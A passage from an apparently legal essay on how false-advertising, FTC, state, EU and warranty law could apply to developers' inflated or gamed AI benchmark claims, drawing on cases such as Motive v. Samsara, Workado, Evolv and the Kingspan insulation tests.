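Listing the test settings in small print will help a developer, but *Southland Sod* suggests that it will not automatically make up for a heading that claims more than the test can support.

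An arbitrator has already applied the Lanham Act to an AI benchmark, in a dispute between Motive and Samsara. Both companies sell dashboard cameras that use AI to warn truck drivers about unsafe driving. Motive paid for two benchmark studies, one by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive's marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026) quotes a press release claiming that Motive's camera gave successful alerts 86% of the time, compared with 21% for Samsara's.

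According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, Samsara complained that the testers had used default settings that differed between devices. Samsara also said they had not properly enabled its camera's seatbelt alert, which therefore never detected an unbelted driver.

In February 2026 the arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million and a permanent injunction. Motive had claimed to be three to four times better than Samsara. Motive's website now carries a notice, reproduced in Fleet Maintenance's *Latest in Motive vs. Samsara legal saga* (2026), that the arbitrator found this claim "literally false". Motive's chief executive told staff that customers chose its cameras after testing them in their own vehicles for months, not because of the studies. If Motive made that argument to the arbitrator, it did not prevent the award.

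The award is a limited guide to how a court would rule. The decision is confidential, so outsiders do not know which of Samsara's objections succeeded. The arbitration also covered an accusation that Motive had accessed Samsara's platform without permission, and press reports do not break down the award between the two disputes.

### When a model card counts as science

AI developers publish many of their scores in model cards, technical reports and *preprints*, which are research papers released before peer review. A developer might argue that these publications are science, which the First Amendment protects, rather than advertising. Three appeals court decisions bear on this defence.

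The Second Circuit's *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc* (2013) concerned two rival drugs that help premature babies breathe. Chiesi, which made one of them, sponsored a study that appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It associated ONY's drug with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death. ONY sued for false advertising, alleging that the authors had deliberately left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital. Those data would supposedly have revealed that the babies given Chiesi's drug were healthier to begin with. The court rejected the claim in four steps:

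1. The Lanham Act covers false statements of fact, and courts should not stretch it to restrict opinion or academic debate.
2. Scientific conclusions can in principle be right or wrong, but they are tentative, and scientists read them as closer to opinion.
3. If an article accurately describes its data and methods, other scientists can judge its conclusions for themselves.
4. Courts are badly equipped to referee scientific disputes.

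The court therefore protected conclusions on a subject of genuine scientific disagreement when authors draw them from non-fraudulent data and accurately describe the data and methods. Chiesi had also promoted the article to customers. ONY challenged that promotion only under state law and did not allege that the promotional material misstated the findings, so that claim failed too.

In *Eastman Chemical Company v. PlastiPure, Incorporated* (2014), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, limited this protection. PlastiPure's sales brochure included a chart that depicted products made from Tritan, a plastic made by its rival Eastman, as having significant activity resembling that of the hormone oestrogen. An affiliated company had tested more than 500 plastic products and published a peer-reviewed article that did not mention Tritan by name. A jury found the claims about Tritan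 false and misleading, and PlastiPure appealed, relying on *ONY*.

The Fifth Circuit started from the rule that a specific, measurable claim is a statement of fact. It distinguished *ONY* because the brochure addressed customers and did not describe data, methods and conflicts of interest, as a full study would. It also reasoned that the Lanham Act would hardly ever be enforceable if advertisers could escape it by making claims about topics that scientists still debate. PlastiPure and its affiliate could continue to research and publish, but they could not use these claims to sell plastic. The court did not decide whether to adopt the special rule for "tests prove" claims, because the jury had found the claim about Tritan itself to be false.

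In *Pacira Biosciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc* (2023), Pacira sued under New Jersey's law of *trade libel*, not the Lanham Act, after a medical journal described its painkiller as "not superior" to standard anaesthetics. Trade libel covers false statements that damage a product's reputation. The Third Circuit held that the description was opinion because the wording was loose, the conclusions were stated tentatively, and the readers were specialists who had the data and methods in front of them.

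Pacira had alleged that the authors cherry-picked studies, but the court said this challenged the conclusion's reliability, not whether the conclusion could be proved true or false. It noted that in Lanham Act cases, reliability may determine whether an advertisement is literally false. The court also declined to hold that New Jersey law protects every scientific statement in an academic journal.

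A technical report that discloses the prompts, tools, number of attempts and known weaknesses has a reasonable claim to *ONY*'s protection, although such reports usually aren't peer reviewed. But the protection covers conclusions, not data such as scores. Scientists may well debate whether a score of 85% means that Model A reasons better than older models, but not whether A got that score with one attempt per task. A report that omits the number of attempts has a weaker claim to protection even for its conclusions, because readers cannot judge them.

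A sales deck that copies the chart without the methods closely resembles PlastiPure's brochure. A launch post is harder to classify. The trial judge in *Eastman* treated PlastiPure's press releases as commercial speech because they were meant to promote its business, but the Fifth Circuit did not rule on this because PlastiPure had objected too late. Most launch posts promote a product that readers can buy immediately, so a court would probably treat them as advertising. Linking to the technical report would not excuse a headline that overstates the report's findings. The Second Circuit said *ONY* would have been a harder case if Chiesi had distorted the article's findings.

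Both *ONY* and *Pacira* make an exception for falsified data, and the Second Circuit pointed out that such data are hard for even experts to detect. A developer that invented its scores would therefore have no protection. Gamed benchmarks are less clear-cut, because the scores are usually genuine. In case 4, a report that attributes another version's score to the product on sale describes its data inaccurately. In case 2, the developer hides a fact that readers need to interpret the data, and a court could reasonably treat that as an inaccurate description too.

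Case 3 most resembles *ONY*, in which an article allegedly omitted an available measurement on purpose and the defendants still won. However, the researchers had presented that measurement at a conference, where other scientists could learn of it. Readers of a report that never mentions nine discarded versions have no such way to learn about them. In case 1, the report may be protected if the developer described honestly and accurately what it tested, but an advertisement based on the same score could still be challenged.

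### Complaints to the National Advertising Division

A company can also complain about a competitor's advertising to the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body run by the non-profit BBB National Programs. The competitor does not have to take part, but NAD may refer it to the FTC if it refuses or ignores the outcome.

In *AI Washing and the Law*, NAD attorney Protzmann describes three cases about AI products. The NAD examined Apple's use of "Available Now" for AI features that were not yet released. It questioned whether Google's promotional content for Gemini implied smoother real-time performance than the model consistently delivers. It also criticised Microsoft for basing productivity claims about its Copilot assistant on users' perceptions instead of objective data.

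The Microsoft case is the most useful for benchmarks because, as in *Castrol*, the evidence did not prove the claim. A survey can accurately report that workers feel more productive without proving that they are. Protzmann adds that performance claims may sometimes require benchmarks or third-party evaluations. A developer that cites a coding benchmark would have objective data, but it would still need to show that customers are more productive with a higher-scoring model.

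### Why the leading developers have not sued each other

There appear to be no reported lawsuits between leading AI developers over benchmark claims. The National Law Review's *Hype Responsibly* (2025) said private suits over exaggerated AI claims were less common than government enforcement, and the examples it gave were suits by investors and consumers. By August 2026, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke had written in *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) that competitors were increasingly willing to sue, but it did not name a case.

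One can only guess at the reasons. A developer that sues over a rival's settings invites scrutiny of its own charts, and Motive is already pursuing a false advertising claim of its own against Samsara. The developer suing might also have to hand over records of its training data and tests. A model may be obsolete before a court decides, and publishing a new chart is far cheaper than suing.

Developers may also be fighting over benchmarks in private. Samsara sued in open court, but Motive moved the advertising dispute to confidential arbitration under a clause in Samsara's terms of service. The size of the award became public because Samsara, a listed company, disclosed it in its annual report. A developer that accepts a rival's terms of service to test the rival's model could be agreeing to a similar clause.

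## Regulators and the evidence required before a claim is made

Regulators can act even though leading AI developers have not sued each other over benchmarks. The FTC requires advertisers to have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. It can therefore win by showing that the evidence was missing, without having to prove the claim false, which is the hardest part of most private lawsuits.

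### The duty to have evidence first

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about a material point. As in the Barclay case, the FTC does not have to show that the advertiser meant to mislead anyone. It also does not have to find a customer who relied on the advertisement.

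The duty to hold evidence, which lawyers call *substantiation*, comes from a 1972 FTC decision about Pfizer's sunburn treatment, Un-Burn. Pfizer advertised that Un-Burn anaesthetised the nerves in burnt skin, and the FTC objected that Pfizer had not tested this properly. The FTC dismissed the complaint but ruled that making a factual claim about a product without a reasonable basis is unfair to consumers. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on six factors, which the FTC repeated in a 1984 policy statement: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and the amount that experts consider reasonable. Searching training data for 500 benchmark questions costs very little compared with training a model, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not afford to check.

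The developer in case 1 can be liable under this rule, though not under fraud law, because an honest belief in a score is not evidence for it. If reasonable customers take the score to mean that the model will do about as well on similar questions it has never seen, the developer needs a basis for that meaning too. A developer that never looked for contamination probably had no such basis when the advertisement appeared, and a good result on a later test would not change that.

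The developer in case 1 may still avoid liability. If it searched its data carefully and missed some questions that a website had reworded, it probably had a reasonable basis for its claim, and the FTC would have to prove the claim false instead. A developer that advertises only the score can also argue, as it would against a rival, that the test run proves the claim, unless customers take the score to mean more than that.

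Public criticism of a benchmark hurts a developer under the substantiation rule, because experts' opinion of a test helps determine whether it counts as evidence. A SWE-bench Verified score, for example, is weaker evidence now that OpenAI has abandoned the benchmark. In a fraud case, such criticism helps the developer because it makes the buyer's trust look careless.

### Workado, IntelliVision, Evolv and Pieces

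Three FTC cases and one from Texas concern AI products whose advertising allegedly went beyond the evidence. All four settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Workado sold a tool meant to distinguish AI writing from human writing, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the figure came from students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% was its accuracy on academic text. Workado had not tested the tool on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that its customers typically submitted.

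The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. When the FTC announced the case, it described 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text and called the tool no better than a coin toss. The complaint does not support that description, because 53.2% measures only how often the tool recognised AI writing. If both figures came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the tool must have correctly identified about 95.8% of the human text (the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5), whereas a coin toss would correctly identify only half of it.

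Nobody had gamed the test, since the students kept their training data out of it and published the weak results along with the strong ones. Workado's mistake was to apply a result for one kind of text to another. A developer would make the same mistake if it advertised a competition mathematics score as proof that its model could do a company's accounts.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars Workado for 20 years from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", such as tests that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado paid nothing, but it had to tell subscribers about the case and must keep records of its testing, including any steps it took to avoid overlap between training data and test data. The FTC therefore already treats a check for contamination as relevant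 to whether an accuracy claim has support. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but it declined.

The order binds only Workado, but the developer in case 3 would have trouble meeting the same standard if the FTC applied it there. The standard requires enough evidence to support a claim in light of all the relevant and reliable evidence. A developer that publishes 85% while holding nine lower scores from equally good versions is ignoring most of its evidence.

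IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers and told them that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It had submitted its algorithms to public tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but according to the FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision, in December 2023 the algorithms were not among the 100 best at avoiding one kind of error, failing to match two pictures of the same person. The company also claimed to have trained its software on "millions of faces", but it had pictures of about 100,000 people and had used technology to create variants of those pictures. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it reworded 500 benchmark questions until it had 10,000, then advertised the result as a test on 10,000 problems.

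IntelliVision also advertised "zero gender or racial bias", although its error rates in the NIST tests differed by sex and region of birth. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported this charge without accepting any one definition of bias. He wrote that IntelliVision had chosen an ambiguous word and left customers to interpret it, so it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates for all groups. "Reliable" and "safe" are at least as ambiguous, and a developer that uses them without defining them takes on the same burden. The January 2025 order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias without competent evidence, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

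In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv, which makes scanners that are meant to detect weapons as people walk through them. More than 800 American schools had the scanners at the time. Evolv had advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. School officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

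According to these allegations, Evolv could offer few false alarms at one setting and better detection at another, but it advertised both together. An AI developer could do the same by advertising a safety score measured with a strict filter on and a usefulness score measured with the filter off. Both scores would be accurate, but customers could not get both results from the same configuration.

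The second charge concerned a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". In a separate statement, Ferguson recounts the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. Keller (2025), in *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*, adds that Evolv published a 25-page version of a 52-page report. Buyers of Intel's processors had similarly accused the company of hidden influence over benchmarks. A developer that commissions an outside evaluation and edits the results would be exposed to the same charge, even if every number left in the report was correct.

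Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv needs competent evidence for any claim about its scanners' performance or about test results. The company also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, and those that had ordered more scanners after using the first ones for 45 days. The FTC did not have to prove reliance to bring the case, but it apparently saw less reason to help customers who knew the scanners from experience.

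Evolv admitted no wrongdoing, and Keller quotes its co-founder saying that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of the technology". The co-founder overlooks the missed knife, but a company accused of lacking evidence can still say that its product works.

The Texas case concerned Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that Pieces developed its own metrics and advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal. A *hallucination* is a false or misleading statement generated by the model. Texas's attorney general alleged in September 2024 that these figures were probably inaccurate.

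A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 summaries is very hard to prove. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support the claim, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Pieces had enough summaries to check, having generated more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But a qualified reviewer has to compare each summary with the patient's record, and the result still depends on which errors the company counts as severe.

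According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement let Pieces choose between clearly disclosing what its metrics meant and having an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosure is much weaker, because a hospital that knows the definition of "severe" still does not know whether anyone checked enough summaries. Pieces paid nothing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

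### The FTC's position in 2026

The federal government has since told the FTC to go easier on AI companies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to review its investigations and past orders, and to seek to change or cancel any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The most prominent result, described in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), came in December 2025, when the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate consumer reviews. The FTC had objected that customers might use the tool to post fake reviews, but it later decided that this possibility did not make the tool illegal.

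Rytr does little to help a developer with a gamed score, because the FTC objected to what customers might do with the tool, not to false claims about how well it worked. The FTC made the Workado order final a month after the Action Plan appeared. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented from the original Rytr case but supported the cases against Evolv and IntelliVision.

In July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It mainly targets developers that secretly steer a model's answers towards ideological or other goals that users would not expect. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the policy could cover changes a developer makes to comply with state law, and that the FTC suggests federal law may override state laws requiring such changes. A developer could reduce its risk by disclosing the goals prominently.

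The FTC accepts that models make mistakes and says that wrong answers alone do not necessarily break the law. But according to DiResta, it adds that a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. A company could do this by publishing an inflated benchmark score.

The theory of hidden goals might also apply to a developer that trains its product to please leaderboard voters at the expense of accuracy. The FTC has not suggested this, and the developer would reply that the product is meant to please users.

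The think tank TechFreedom argues that general promises of accuracy, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", cannot support a deception case (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026, *Comments of TechFreedom*). It says that to decide whether a chatbot is accurate in general, the FTC would have to rule on which facts and sources are right, and that the First Amendment forbids this. It compares such a case to a 2004 petition about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", on which the FTC's chairman declined to act.

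Szóka and colleagues accept that some claims are easy to disprove. They cite a case against Agora Financial, which had advertised a book containing a plan that was "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, although nobody had tested it. A claim that a model scores "85% on benchmark X" is much closer to that kind of claim than to a claim that the model is "accurate", since anyone with access to the model and the questions can rerun the test. They also say that the FTC has challenged advertising based on the content of media only where health was at stake. If a court adopted that limit and treated a model's answers as media content, claims about coding scores would be harder to police. But the danger they describe is that the government would decide contested political questions, and marking a coding test doesn't require that.

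Three advocacy groups that filed comments on the same day also want the FTC to withdraw the statement, but they defend its earlier cases. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) distinguishes what a company says about its product from what the product outputs. On this view, the FTC was right to pursue Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv over their advertising, but it should not judge a chatbot's answers. A claim that rests on a gamed benchmark is a company's statement about its product, like the advertising in those cases.

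The groups consider benchmarks too flawed for the law to require developers to publish them, but suitable as evidence for claims that developers choose to make. These positions are hard to reconcile because, under the Workado order, a test counts as evidence only if the profession generally accepts that it gives accurate results, and the flaws the groups describe are reasons for professionals not to accept benchmarks. A developer could still meet the standard with a good benchmark and a narrow claim.

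The statement was still a proposal when DiResta wrote about it in mid-August 2026. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and courts would not have to follow it.

### Why the FTC often recovers no money

One reason Workado and Evolv paid nothing is the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). For decades the FTC had made companies repay their customers under section 13(b) of its statute, which allows it to seek injunctions. The Court held that an injunction can only stop present or future violations, so the FTC could no longer use the section to obtain repayment. Volkswagen had repaid its buyers before this ruling.

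The FTC's commissioners disagreed about whether the ruling let them release schools from their contracts with Evolv. One thought this was a form of compensation, which section 13(b) does not allow. Ferguson thought the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority" but within it, because the schools got no money back and Evolv only had to stop enforcing the contracts.

The FTC can still recover customers' money under section 19. Unless the company has broken a specific FTC rule, the FTC must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The developer's state of mind therefore matters a great deal when the FTC seeks a refund, even though it is irrelevant to getting an advertisement withdrawn. The developer in case 1 would probably keep its revenue, while those in cases 2 and 4 might not.

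Breaking an FTC order is more expensive. When the FTC announced the Workado settlement, the maximum penalty was $53,088 for each violation.

### State law and the burden of proof

State consumer statutes fill some of this gap. The Texas statute used against Pieces prohibits "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices", and Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that many other states have similar wording. Customers can often sue too, but Texas excludes businesses with assets of $25 million or more, probably including most large hospitals, so the attorney general may be the only one who can use the statute on their behalf.

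New York law lets consumers sue over false advertising without proving intent or reliance, and entitles each injured consumer to at least $500. A class of 10,000 subscribers that won in federal court could recover $5 million even if each had lost only a few dollars.

Private claimants in California cannot require advertisers to substantiate their claims, as the FTC can. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a non-profit group sued a maker of homeopathic remedies, arguing that no scientific evidence supported the company's claims and that the company should have to prove them. The California Court of Appeal refused to shift the burden of proof to the company. California law allows the attorney general and certain other public officials to demand an advertiser's evidence, and the court reasoned that legislators had deliberately withheld this power from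 private claimants. Private claimants must therefore prove that a claim is false or misleading.

For a subscriber in case 1, this could decide the lawsuit. The FTC could point out that the developer never checked its training data, but the subscriber would have to show that the model does worse than its score suggests, for example by testing it on new questions of the same difficulty. A claim to have proof from tests is easier to attack, because a subscriber can disprove it by showing that no such tests exist.

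### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 deals with tests more explicitly than section 5 does. A trader may not mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, which include the "results and material features of tests" carried out on it. The number of attempts and the version tested are arguably material features, so a developer in case 3 or 4 could break the rule even if it reported its score correctly. As in the US, the information must be likely to affect the average consumer's decision, such as whether to buy.

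The Directive also covers honest mistakes. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013), an Austrian travel company's brochure said that certain hotels were available only through the company. The hotels had promised this but broke their promise. The EU's Court of Justice held that the false statement could be an unfair practice even if the company had taken all reasonable care. So if a regulator could show that the advertisement in case 1 was misleading, the developer could not defend itself by explaining how carefully it had searched its training data.

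National courts and regulators can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The FTC's rule is similar, but the Directive does not expressly require the trader to have had the evidence before advertising.

The UK replaced its version of these rules in April 2025 with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The prohibitions are similar, but the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a company has broken them, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC has no comparable power to fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. The UK advertising industry's own code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, is closer to the *Pfizer* rule because it requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective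 claims before publication.

The Directive and the consumer provisions of the 2024 Act protect only people acting outside their business. The FTC acted to protect manufacturers in IntelliVision's case and schools in Evolv's, but a European bank that bought a model because of its benchmark scores could not rely on either law. Both jurisdictions have separate rules on misleading advertising to businesses, but the bank would usually do better to start with its contract.

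## Warranties and products that differ from what was tested

A bank that ordered a model scoring 85% and received one that scores 78% can sue for breach of contract without proving what the developer knew. A *warranty* is a promise about what a product is or does, and a seller breaches it by delivering something that does not match, so ignorance is no defence for the developer in case 1. But the buyer has to establish what the developer promised, and developers' contracts disclaim much of what their launch announcements say.

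In the US, the rules come mainly from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted.

### What a published score promises

Under section 2-313 of the UCC, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, a seller can create an *express warranty* by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing the buyer a sample or model. The statement, promise, description, sample or model must become part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty, but opinion and praise do not count under the same section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*. A seller who says only "best coding model" therefore promises very little. "85% on benchmark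 X" is at least as specific as a seller's claim that a hay baler was only two years old, which OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* notes as an express warranty.

The harder question is how much a developer warrants by claiming 85%. On a narrow reading, the developer promises only that the model on sale got that score, which is untrue only in case 4. On a broad reading, the developer also promises that the model has the ability the score is supposed to measure. The developers in cases 1 and 2 would then be in breach if their models did much worse on new questions, as would the developer in case 5 if its model behaved less safely outside the test. A buyer in case 3 would gain little from the broad reading, because selection alone adds so few points.

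Which reading applies will usually depend on the wording. "Scored 85% on X" reports a past result, while "Fixes 85% of software bugs", with X in a footnote, describes what the product does. A model that fixes 60% of bugs does not fit that description. The strongest promise may come from a sales email rather than an advertisement. If the bank asks whether the model will do as well on the bank's own code and the sales team replies yes, that answer leaves little room for interpretation.

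A buyer who distrusted the score may also have a stronger claim under warranty law than under fraud law. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), CBS had doubted the seller's financial figures before it completed its purchase of a group of magazines. New York's highest court still let CBS enforce the warranty that the figures were accurate, because CBS had relied on the warranty as part of what it was buying. In *Rogath v. Siebenmann* (1997), a dispute over a painting attributed to Francis Bacon, the Second Circuit explained that a buyer who learns of the problem from the seller and goes ahead without reserving its rights normally loses the warranty, but a buyer who learns of it from others may keep it. In New York, then, press articles about contamination might not defeat a warranty claim, but an admission in the developer's own model card could. Some other states require the buyer to have relied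 on the truth of the warranted statement.

A seller can also turn a third party's statement into the seller's own warranty by bringing it into the bargaining. The Oregon Supreme Court held this in *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales* (1977), a dispute about a boat in which the statement came from a hull survey. A developer whose sales team forwards a leaderboard rank to a customer is doing much the same thing. If the customer finds the leaderboard independently and never discusses it with the developer, the rank is much less likely to be part of the bargain.

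### Whether a leaderboard version is a "sample or model"

Under the UCC, a sample is taken from the goods themselves, while a "model" is a specimen or prototype that the seller offers for inspection when the goods are not at hand. All the goods delivered must conform to the model. The special version in case 4 looks a lot like a prototype, and if the developer supplied it for the bank's three-month trial, the bank has a simple claim to an equally good product.

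A leaderboard entry is harder to treat as a sample of the product, because most buyers know an entry on Chatbot Arena only by its rank and have never knowingly used it. Buyers would have a stronger argument that the rank described the product, since it appeared under the product's name. Meta's "experimental" label on its Llama 4 entry would weaken both arguments.

Trying a model before buying it can also reduce the buyer's warranty protection. Under section 2-316, a buyer who has examined the goods or a sample as fully as it wished gets no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. Express warranties still apply, so the bank should ask for the score in writing even if it runs its own trial.

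### Insulation that changed after its fire test

A well-documented example of case 4 is Kooltherm K15, an insulation board that the Irish company Kingspan sold for use on tall buildings. The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, examined K15 because of the conditions that Kingspan's testing and marketing had created in the trade, even though the tower contained little of it.

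In 2005 a wall containing Kingspan's K15 board passed a large-scale fire test, BS 8414. According to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report*, the inquiry found that the wall's components were "not representative of a typical external wall". Kingspan changed the board's composition in 2006 and kept relying on the 2005 test without disclosing the change.

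In December 2007 Kingspan tested the new board behind aluminium panels on a six-metre rig. Chakelian (2020) reports that one of Kingspan's observers called the result a "raging inferno". The testing body stopped the test early because the fire threatened its laboratory, and the board kept burning after the heat source was out. Kingspan kept the board on the market despite the tests of 2007 and 2008, which the inquiry described as "disastrous".

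Kingspan also had certificates. The Irish Times' *Grenfell fire* (2024) quotes the inquiry's finding that the company concealed from one certifier, the British Board of Agrément, that the product on sale in 2008 differed from the one tested in 2005. A second certificate, from 2009, contained false statements. The Journal reports the inquiry's conclusion that Kingspan made a "calculated decision" to use it to distract from the lack of test evidence. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* says such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of Grenfell's refurbishment.

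Kingspan replies that K15 made up about 5% of the insulation bought for the tower, that the contractors used it without Kingspan's knowledge, and that the inquiry blamed the cladding panels for the fire's rapid spread in its first report. These points are a serious answer to anyone who blames K15 for the fire, but they don't answer a builder elsewhere who ordered the board that had passed the test and received a different one under the same name. The inquiry had no power to decide civil liability, but such a builder would not need its findings about concealment to claim for breach of warranty. Evidence of when the board changed and what each version was made of could be enough.

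The 2005 test would have been misleading even if K15's composition had stayed the same, because it tested a whole wall and not K15 alone. Fox and O'Reilly, in *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?*, explain that Kingspan presented the result as clearance for K15 in any building over 18 metres, whatever else the wall contained. AI developers can make the same mistake with coding benchmarks. The score is often for a model working inside a *scaffold*, which is software that feeds it files, runs its code and lets it try again. A customer who buys only the model gets one part of the system that was tested.

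Some changes after a test matter less. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and if the compressed version still scores 85%, the customer has lost nothing worth suing over. The developer can check the score by running the benchmark again, as Kingspan did with its rig, and the important thing is what it then tells its customers.

### Merchantability, clause by clause

A merchant's goods must also meet a minimum standard, called *merchantability*, even if nobody promises it. Section 2-314, which appears in Open Casebook's *UCC 2-314, -315 and -714 Implied Warranties, Remedy for Breach of Warranty*, sets several conditions, and the goods must meet all that apply.

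Merchantable goods must "pass without objection in the trade" under the contract description. This could help a developer in case 1 or 2. If traces of public benchmarks are common in training data, people in the trade may not object to a model merely because its training data contains some. People did object to Meta's arena entry, but their complaint was about the score. The standard version of Maverick might well have passed without objection if it had been described as a downloadable model ranked 32nd.

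The goods must be of even quality across all units, within the variations the agreement allows. A developer that sends some customers' requests to a cheaper version of its model at busy times without telling them might fail this condition, if the UCC applies to hosted models at all.

Goods must conform to any promises made "on the container or label". A hosted model has no container, and the closest thing to a label is its product page or model card. If a court treated either as a label, this requirement would help a buyer who could not show that the benchmark score was part of the basis of the bargain.

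Most disputes are about the remaining condition, that goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes, and the law on cars is the best guide to it.

### Cars that drive well but lack the tested property

A car with a defeat device usually starts, steers and stops as well as any other. American courts disagree about how much more a car must do to be merchantable. In *Troup v. Toyota* (2013), Prius owners complained that a fault in the fuel tank shortened the distance they could drive between fill-ups. The Ninth Circuit held that the cars were merchantable because the fault did not make them unsafe or inoperable, or drastically reduce their range. But in *Isip v. Mercedes-Benz* (2007), which involved a car that smelled, lurched and gave off smoke, the California Court of Appeal rejected the view that a car is merchantable just because it gets its owner from one place to another.

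In *Biederman v. FCA*, owners of Ram pickup trucks alleged that the diesel engines contained defeat devices that hid an emissions problem. As Tushnet explains in *"Defeat devices" in trucks plausibly deceptive* (2025), a federal judge in California let them argue that the trucks were unmerchantable because nobody could legally drive them. California prohibits driving a vehicle whose required pollution controls are not working properly.

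AI buyers will rarely be able to argue that a model is unmerchantable because it is illegal to use, since using a model that memorised a benchmark is normally legal. A hospital that is legally allowed to use only software that has passed a prescribed test might have this argument if the version delivered to it had not passed. Otherwise, the *Troup* standard suggests that a model advertised as scoring 85% is still merchantable if it scores 75% on new questions, but may not be if it scores 30%.

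The EU's Court of Justice has gone much further than the American courts. Its 2022 ruling concerned Volkswagens whose exhaust controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C. According to the summary in the court's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), a car with a prohibited defeat device does not conform to the contract even if it has official approval and its owner may drive it. The defect is not minor, so the buyer may be able to cancel the sale, even if they would have bought the car knowing about the device.

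An English judge declined to follow this ruling in July 2026. About 1.6 million people had sued manufacturers over diesel cars, arguing that a prohibited defeat device automatically meant a car was not of satisfactory quality, the English counterpart of merchantability. Cockerill (2026) rejected this argument in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* because English law requires a court to consider all the circumstances. These could include the price, the manufacturer's public statements, the risk of having the car taken off the road, and whether buyers of luxury diesels cared about emissions. Lowering emissions can also worsen fuel economy, handling and noise.

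The claimants did not lose on quality altogether. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) says only that the contract arguments need fuller evidence. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) also describes the issue as still open, and predicts that English and EU law will diverge on defeat devices.

Cockerill's approach would often help an AI developer. A company that wanted a model for writing code might well have preferred the standard version of Maverick to the one customised for arena voters. Under an all-the-circumstances test, that preference is evidence that the standard version was good enough. But if the developer had expressly warranted that the customer would receive the version on the leaderboard, the preference would affect only the customer's loss.

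### The ordinary purpose of a general model

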